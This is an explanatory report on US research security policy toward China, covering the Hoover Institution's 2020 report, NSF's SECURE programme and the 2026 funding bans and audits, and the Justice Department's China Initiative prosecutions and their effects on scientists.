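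*Global Engagement* proposed a body made up of several government agencies, whereas universities run SECURE with government money. They cannot simply tell a colleague at another institution what an intelligence agency knows, and they rely heavily on open sources. The Hoover Institution planned for its researchers and their partners to combine scientific publications, patents, company records and policy documents, and to map relationships among institutions. In the Harbin example, such a tool could save the small college weeks of searching if the professor's military work appeared in some public source.

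The main tool is ARGUS, a platform for checking prospective partners. *National Science Foundation's SECURE Analytics Initiative Expands to Include Innovative AI Partner* (NSF SECURE Analytics, 2025) describes closed sessions in which university users tried an early version, and a plan to offer a low-cost basic edition. Keiser, NSF's research security chief, told the House committee on 15 July 2026 that the first release would come later that month (*Protecting American Innovation*, 2026). It is unclear whether that release took place.

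### The March 2026 letter

In March 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, wrote a letter urging NSF to pause SECURE's funding and investigate the programme's two lead universities (Select Committee on China, 2026). He objected that faculty at both had been writing papers with Chinese defence institutions while the universities designed safeguards for others. One University of Washington professor, he wrote, had worked with nearly all of the Seven Sons and had almost 100 publications from those and similar collaborations between 2011 and 2025. He also cited a 2024 paper that Texas A&M faculty wrote with Harbin Institute of Technology on hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths of light and has uses in surveillance and missile guidance.

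Moolenaar had found an embarrassing inconsistency, but he overstated some of his examples. He warned that University of Washington staff might be supporting "PLA-funded operational research" through a paper written with members of a PLA unit. The title in his footnote shows that the paper is about a procedure for opening blocked coronary arteries. He described another Chinese partner's work on hypersonic vehicles and armour-piercing materials, but the joint paper was about a dental ceramic. A weapons laboratory might still learn something about ceramics from dental research, and somebody would have to read the paper to find out. Hoover had recommended this sort of case-by-case assessment in 2020.

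The universities defended themselves in general terms. A University of Washington spokesman said the university went "above and beyond" SECURE's guidance, according to The College Fix's *U. Washington responds to congressman's concerns about ties to Chinese military*. Texas A&M's spokesperson said the university system had significantly strengthened its framework in 2022 and would address any confirmed violations. All the Texas A&M papers in Moolenaar's letter appeared after that change, although some of the research may have been done before it.

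NSF told The College Fix that it would reply to the committee directly, but it does not appear to have published a reply. In a letter of 2 April (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), two Democrats, Ro Khanna and Grace Meng, urged NSF to continue the programme. They praised SECURE's use of data and warned against policies with "chilling effects" on Asian American communities, but did not mention Moolenaar's accusations. In July, Keiser still described SECURE to Moolenaar's committee as an active programme.

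### From graded risk to bans by list

Moolenaar had also asked whether NSF would ban the use of its grants for research with any organization on a US government restricted list. In July 2026 NSF announced that it intended to do so in fiscal 2027, which began that October. Under the planned rule, universities would have to keep NSF money out of such collaborations. Senior researchers who hold active positions at listed organizations, or receive funding from them, could not use NSF money either.

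NSF already had a more gradual approach. Under its TRUST framework (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), reviewers of grant proposals examine researchers' foreign appointments, check whether they were disclosed, and consider foreseeable national security problems with the research itself. NSF tested the framework on quantum information science in fiscal 2025 and extended it to many technology programmes the following year. Like the Hoover proposal, TRUST allows for judgement, but the funder makes the assessment, and the framework does not cover projects without NSF money.

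The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, combines the two approaches. In its guidance for 2026, the Department of War (2026) prohibits the use of its money for fundamental research with bodies on any of 13 lists. Officials assess other ties by degree. If a researcher has written papers with someone at a listed body in the past five years, the project needs measures to reduce the risk, but officials may not reject it for coauthorship alone. Harbin Engineering University is on the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, so the laboratory in the hypothetical Harbin example could not use Pentagon money for the work, whatever its purpose.

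A small college can check the list in minutes, without knowing Chinese or anything about sonar, and every university gets the same answer. But the list doesn't distinguish between projects. It includes all of the Seven Sons, but also big general universities such as Fudan in Shanghai and Moscow State University. A ban covers their harmless research too, unless an official grants a waiver on national security grounds. The list also misses any military laboratory that the government has not yet identified.

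The audits of August 2026 went beyond the Pentagon's own grants. The Department of War gave the 30 universities two weeks to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and end the problematic ones, or risk losing eligibility for future federal research funding. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that officials did not explain why they chose these 30. In *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026), Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, said she feared universities would be held responsible for partnerships formed before the list existed. The council had helped develop the first version of the list, and she said most of the council's members had since moved away from the institutions on it.

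The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it identified, taking more than 80 "termination-related actions" between them, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Moolenaar described these as the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities of concern in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar* (2026). This differs from the Pentagon's announcement, because its total included precautionary terminations involving bodies that were not on the list, and the list has Russian and Iranian institutions as well as Chinese ones.

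The total is fewer than three actions per university. Without knowing what the research was about, nobody can tell whether the universities ended dangerous projects or harmless ones. The Pentagon praised seven of them for moving quickly and going beyond minimum compliance. After that announcement, a university lawyer would have little reason to recommend a long OPSEC review when cutting the tie is cheaper and earns official praise. Moolenaar's Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act would extend the funding prohibition to all federal research agencies.

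### How much the report influenced policy

The Pentagon's list goes back to section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which Congress passed in 2018, two years before the Hoover report. Congress later strengthened the provision several times. AAU traces NSPM-33 to an interagency group that Congress required in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, also before the report. Keiser testified that a 2019 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on security, had informed NSF's approach, and she did not mention the Hoover report.

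There is better evidence that the report influenced SECURE. When the Hoover Institution announced its role in SECURE, it named the 2020 report as one of two publications in which its scholars had pioneered methods for studying research security, and said the programme would let them develop those methods further. Diamond and two Hoover colleagues, Matt Pottinger and Matthew Turpin, wrote in a letter to the editor of the *Stanford Review* that the project "builds on the insights" of the report. Hoover has an interest in claiming this influence, but Tiffert and Gamache's involvement in the project makes the claim believable.

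Their presence shows that the report influenced how SECURE's researchers work, but not that it led Congress to write section 10338. A drafter's account or a citation in the Act's legislative history could show that it did, but Hoover and its scholars point to neither. Congress could easily have got the idea of an information-sharing body from someone else.

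## The report and the Justice Department's China Initiative

The federal government was already prosecuting scientists over their links with China when Hoover released *Global Engagement*. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 as a campaign against trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government). According to the Department of Justice (2020), about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The Initiative ran until 23 February 2022.

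The China Initiative was not limited to academics. In *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ellis (2022) lists other objectives, such as closer review of Chinese investment and making covert agents of the Chinese government register. He credits the Initiative with getting Chinese state media to register and with helping regulators revoke or refuse the US licences of three Chinese telecommunications companies.

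### Why prosecutors charged academics over undisclosed ties

From the start, Sessions named research laboratories and universities as targets of Chinese espionage. The department later called academia one of the "most vulnerable sectors" because of its openness. It worried about "non-traditional collectors", meaning professors and students who gather technology for China but are not professional spies. Matthews (2022), writing in a magazine for engineering educators, reports that the department asked all 93 US attorneys and 56 FBI field offices to look for cases. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the Los Angeles Times (*Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling*, 2021) that this pressured officials to produce indictments with some connection to China.

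Investigators paid particular attention to Chinese talent programmes, which offer foreign-based scientists money and laboratories for working in China, often part-time. But most federally funded basic research is meant for publication, so professors usually have few secrets to steal. An undeclared post, grant or bank account was much easier to document than theft. Prosecutors could charge the failure to declare it as a false statement, which carries up to five years in prison, or as wire fraud, which carries up to 20.

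Critics said that universities and grant agencies would normally have dealt with such omissions themselves. John Demers, who led the Initiative until mid-2021, answered that the omissions "go to the core of integrity of an academic institution", because readers need to know who paid for research. Some of the concealment was serious. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences. Ellis writes that Wuhan University of Technology had paid him $50,000 a month.

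Other prosecutions failed. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, with wire fraud and false statements over his work for NASA. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that an FBI agent admitted at the trial to using Google Translate on a form in order to link Hu to the Chinese military. The jury deadlocked. Wu (2021) opens his commentary, *A Deeper Look at Department of Justice Data and the "China Initiative"*, by quoting a juror who called it "the most ridiculous case". Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu in September 2021, finding that no rational jury could conclude he had schemed to defraud NASA. The university, which had fired Hu, reinstated him and gave him $300,000 to restart his laboratory.

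In January 2021, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant and of failing to disclose $19 million from a Chinese university. MIT paid for his defence and said the $19 million had gone to the institute. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, before trial, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the affiliations when he applied.

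Hu's case failed for lack of intent and Chen's largely for lack of a clear duty to disclose. The common disclosure forms that followed NSPM-33 help with Chen's problem, but not with a federal investigator's inability to read Chinese. "Global Engagement" called for country specialists to help review partnerships, and Hu's trial is a good argument for involving them.

### Counting the cases

The department never defined a China Initiative case or published an official total, so outsiders counted cases themselves. Jeremy Wu of APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, counted 77 known cases against 162 people. Ellis gives 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft, and 12 "matters" involving fraud on universities or grant-making institutions. The Wire China cites an investigation by *MIT Technology Review* that found that about 20 US-based academics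 had been indicted, only one of them formally accused of stealing secrets. The longer list in APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* also includes government scientists.

| Source | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department web page, June 2021 | Prosecutions the department chose to list | 71 |
| Jeremy Wu | All known cases | 77 cases, 162 people |
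| Ellis | Economic espionage or trade-secret prosecutions | 16 |
| Ellis | Fraud on universities or grant-making institutions | 12 |
| *MIT Technology Review* | US-based academics indicted | about 20 |
| APA Justice | Academic and government scientists | 24 |

Much of the difference comes from what each person counted. Wu's figure includes companies, hackers and intelligence officers as well as professors, and one case can have many defendants. The figure can also be higher than the department's because some cases, including Chen's, never appeared on the official page.

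On 19 November 2021, as a review of the Initiative was starting, the department removed at least 20 cases from its official page and added about four. According to APA Justice, the deletions included Hu's acquittal and six dismissed cases. Anyone who counted from the page after that date would have missed many of the failed prosecutions. This may be one reason Ellis, writing in March 2022, lists only 12 fraud matters, while *MIT Technology Review* identified 23 research integrity cases. He may also have left out scientists charged with visa fraud, since they were not accused of defrauding a university.

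*MIT Technology Review*'s total of one academic accused of theft depends on who counts as an academic. APA Justice lists two cases that include trade-secret charges. One, against a University of Virginia researcher, was dismissed. In the other, two researchers at a children's hospital in Ohio pleaded guilty and went to prison. The total is one if the hospital researchers are not counted as academics.

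By spring 2022, APA Justice's list showed nine cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal, ten that had ended in guilty pleas or verdicts, and five that were still open. In two of the open cases, the defendants were contesting guilty verdicts by juries. Prosecutors often won, but mostly on charges of false statements, tax offences and fraud, which does not support the idea that they had uncovered many spies on campus.

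### How the Initiative compares with the Hoover report

China Initiative prosecutors pursued individuals for alleged crimes. The 254 papers that Tiffert and Stoff examined were mostly examples of lawful collaboration, and Tiffert, Stoff and Gamache wanted institutions to change how they chose partners.

The report and the Initiative overlap on nondisclosure, since hiding foreign posts and funding was among Hoover's six risks. In the survey's examples, the people hiding information were mainly Chinese coauthors who had obscured their defence work, while the Initiative's academic defendants were researchers in the United States accused of misleading their funders, employers or the immigration authorities. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that the Justice Department should separate research integrity from espionage, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under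 scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). Hoover's list of risks would also have benefited from separating the two.

The Hoover report and federal prosecutors also portrayed scientific ties as a channel to the Chinese military. On 23 July 2020, a week before the report's launch, the Justice Department publicised visa-fraud charges against four Chinese researchers at American universities. It dropped those cases and a similar fifth one a year later. Law360's *Overheated* describes documents that revealed doubts inside the FBI about whether the scientists had broken the law. German said that even FBI analysts seemed to find the effort to connect the defendants to the military "overwrought".

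Two of the Seven Sons did appear in successful trade-secret prosecutions. An FBI official told Matthews that Harbin Engineering University was a main sponsor of a scheme to steal a Houston company's formula for syntactic foam, a buoyant material used in offshore drilling and warships. A jury convicted the engineer Shan Shi of conspiracy to steal trade secrets but cleared him of economic espionage, and the judge called the technology "relatively pedestrian". The other case involved Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted of trying to steal jet-engine fan technology from GE Aviation. These cases support Hoover's wariness of the seven universities, but they are weak evidence that joint papers are dangerous, because the secrets belonged to companies.

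There appears to be no public evidence that either the report or the Initiative drew on the other. The Initiative began 20 months before the report, so the report cannot have inspired it. Stoff traced his research to his own work at the Defense Department. The Wire China includes Joske's 2018 study of PLA scientists among the events leading up to Sessions's announcement but does not claim that Sessions relied on it.

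The one visible connection is Gamache's employer, the Texas A&M University System. His office there used a publications database to identify its researchers' collaborators and those collaborators' funders, then compared the results with what the researchers had disclosed. It found more than 100 faculty members involved with a Chinese talent programme, of whom five had disclosed it. Only one faced a serious criminal charge, and Matthews infers that the university found ways to resolve the others' failures to report. This is close to what Hoover recommended, and it spared many people a federal investigation.

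The exception was Zhengdong Cheng, a chemical engineer. Federal agents arrested him in August 2020, less than a month after the Hoover report's launch, when he returned from Texas A&M's campus in Qatar. According to a defence filing, investigators had coordinated his return with university officials. The FBI thanked the university system for its "significant assistance". Cheng spent 13 months in jail. He eventually admitted making false statements about work for two Chinese universities, neither of them among the Seven Sons. Most of the nine original charges were dropped. Gamache would not discuss the case, and nothing public connects it with his work for Hoover. But it shows why a scientist might be nervous about a university review office, which can report an undisclosed tie to the dean or to the FBI.

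### Fear, lost research and the case for the Initiative

In a September 2021 letter, 177 Stanford faculty members asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to end the Initiative. They wrote that it was harming American competitiveness in research and "fueling biases that, in turn, raise concerns about racial profiling". Hundreds of professors elsewhere later signed the letter.

Surveys support what they said about fear. Matthews cites one by University of Arizona researchers and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Asian Americans, in which half the scientists of Chinese heritage were anxious about government surveillance. Yasheng Huang, an MIT economist who leads the Asian American Scholar Forum, described its 2021 survey, in which nearly 80 per cent of Chinese American faculty expressed fear about doing science in the United States. These proportions are too large to dismiss,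 even though both organisations campaign on these issues and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Visa restrictions and a rise in anti-Asian hate crime in the same years would also have frightened people.

The loss to US research is harder to measure. According to the Hoover Institution, Huang said at a Hoover meeting in 2024 that the law-enforcement approach had cut the productivity of US-based scientists by up to 11 per cent. His claim is narrower in the transcript, published in the Hoover Institution's *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship* (2024). He was describing a paper he had reviewed, apparently for the journal *PNAS*, which put the loss at about 8 to 11 per cent among life scientists and found it greatest among the most productive. He did not name the authors or say which scientists they had compared. The figure should not be applied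 to physics or engineering, the fields closest to Hoover's survey.

Ellis thought the press and advocacy groups had misjudged the Initiative. He argued that Chinese intelligence services and talent programmes deliberately recruit people of Chinese descent, so a fair investigation would still produce mostly ethnically Chinese defendants. He compared this with investigations of the Irish Republican Army, which probably involved many Irish Americans. He also argued that prosecutors often could not use their best evidence because it was classified, and that the Initiative had made universities far more careful about reporting foreign money.

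His last point has support from Allen DiPalma, who runs the trade compliance office at the University of Pittsburgh. DiPalma told Matthews of a "tremendous uptick" in disclosures, though he also spoke of a chilling effect. Ellis's argument about recruitment could explain why so many defendants were of Chinese descent, but it does not excuse charging Chen over a disclosure that nobody had required. Andrew Lelling, an architect of the Initiative and a former US attorney in Massachusetts, thought the academic part had "all but run its course" because universities now understood the problem, and he favoured shutting down parts of the programme.

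The Justice Department ended the China Initiative without conceding that it had been biased. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech he gave as assistant attorney general for national security, Olsen (2022) said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. But he said that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He thought the resulting loss of trust could damage national security.

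Olsen replaced the Initiative with a strategy covering several hostile states. In research cases, his division would now choose between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies by weighing the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, and the connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to be prosecuted. Ellis warned that universities would conclude grant fraud no longer mattered, but Olsen had kept criminal charges available. WFDD (2022), a public radio station, reported that he also stood by the pending cases.

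### Hoover's meeting of November 2024

Hoover discussed the Initiative's effects with scientists and China scholars at a meeting on 7 November 2024. Zhenan Bao, a Stanford chemical engineer, said that FBI agents had visited colleagues and graduate students unannounced, and that people on campus had told Chinese American colleagues to go back to their country. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist, said the Initiative "did incredible damage".

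Tiffert largely agreed. He said "unfortunate choices" had left pain and mistrust, and that policymakers who woke up "in a panic" to a neglected problem had overcorrected and caused harm. But he rejected treating China like other research partners, saying "China is not Canada; China is not Germany." He gave the example of a paper in the biology journal *Cell* whose authors withheld their data because of China's data security laws. He doubted the journal would have allowed authors from almost anywhere else to do this.

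The panel disagreed more over NSDD-189. Michelson and Bao valued its clear line between open and restricted research. Tiffert wanted to preserve the open area but said that some actors treated it as "a pantry they can raid". He warned that scientists would invite "heavy handed intervention" if they did nothing beyond complying with export rules. He hoped that SECURE would give them the information to manage risks themselves. When Steven Koonin, a Hoover physicist, suggested leaving the decision to funding agencies, Tiffert replied that this could sharply reduce the freedom scientists had under NSDD-189. The Pentagon's audits and NSF's planned ban in 2026 were much like the intervention he had feared.

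### The 2026 discrimination audit and attempts at revival

Much of the scrutiny of scientists now comes from the agencies that fund them. At the request of five House Democrats, GAO, Congress's audit office, examined whether five of these agencies guard against discrimination. Its report, *Research Security* (21 January 2026), found that all five used several levels of review so that no single official could decide a case. But only NSF required its research security staff to take training that addressed bias, and none of the five had assessed whether its safeguards worked.

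The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the only agency with usable data on race. China was involved in 570 of its 657 allegations of improper foreign influence, and most of the researchers whose cases it reviewed identified as Asian. GAO found no statistically significant difference between races in the proportion of cases that ended in a serious violation. This is some evidence against bias, because if officials had opened cases against Asian researchers on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those cases should have ended that way. But NIH itself decided what counted as a violation, and its figures don't cover the Justice Department or the other four agencies.

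GAO recommended that all five agencies assess their safeguards. NASA and NIH agreed, NSF said it would consider the idea, and the Energy Department objected that it had already designed its process to prevent discrimination. The Defense Department did not comment.

Within two weeks of the Initiative's end, Ellis had called for reviving it. In September 2024 the House passed two Republican bills that would have brought back something like it, and in January 2026 lawmakers abandoned another House proposal. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, nevertheless thinks the country is "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", with many more investigations of academics linked to China, though few have led to charges.

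Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention over samples of *E. coli* bacteria that prosecutors said he had smuggled into the country. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the government ordered his deportation. Colleagues said he had obtained the samples in a routine way. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, sees a broader move from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less public attention.
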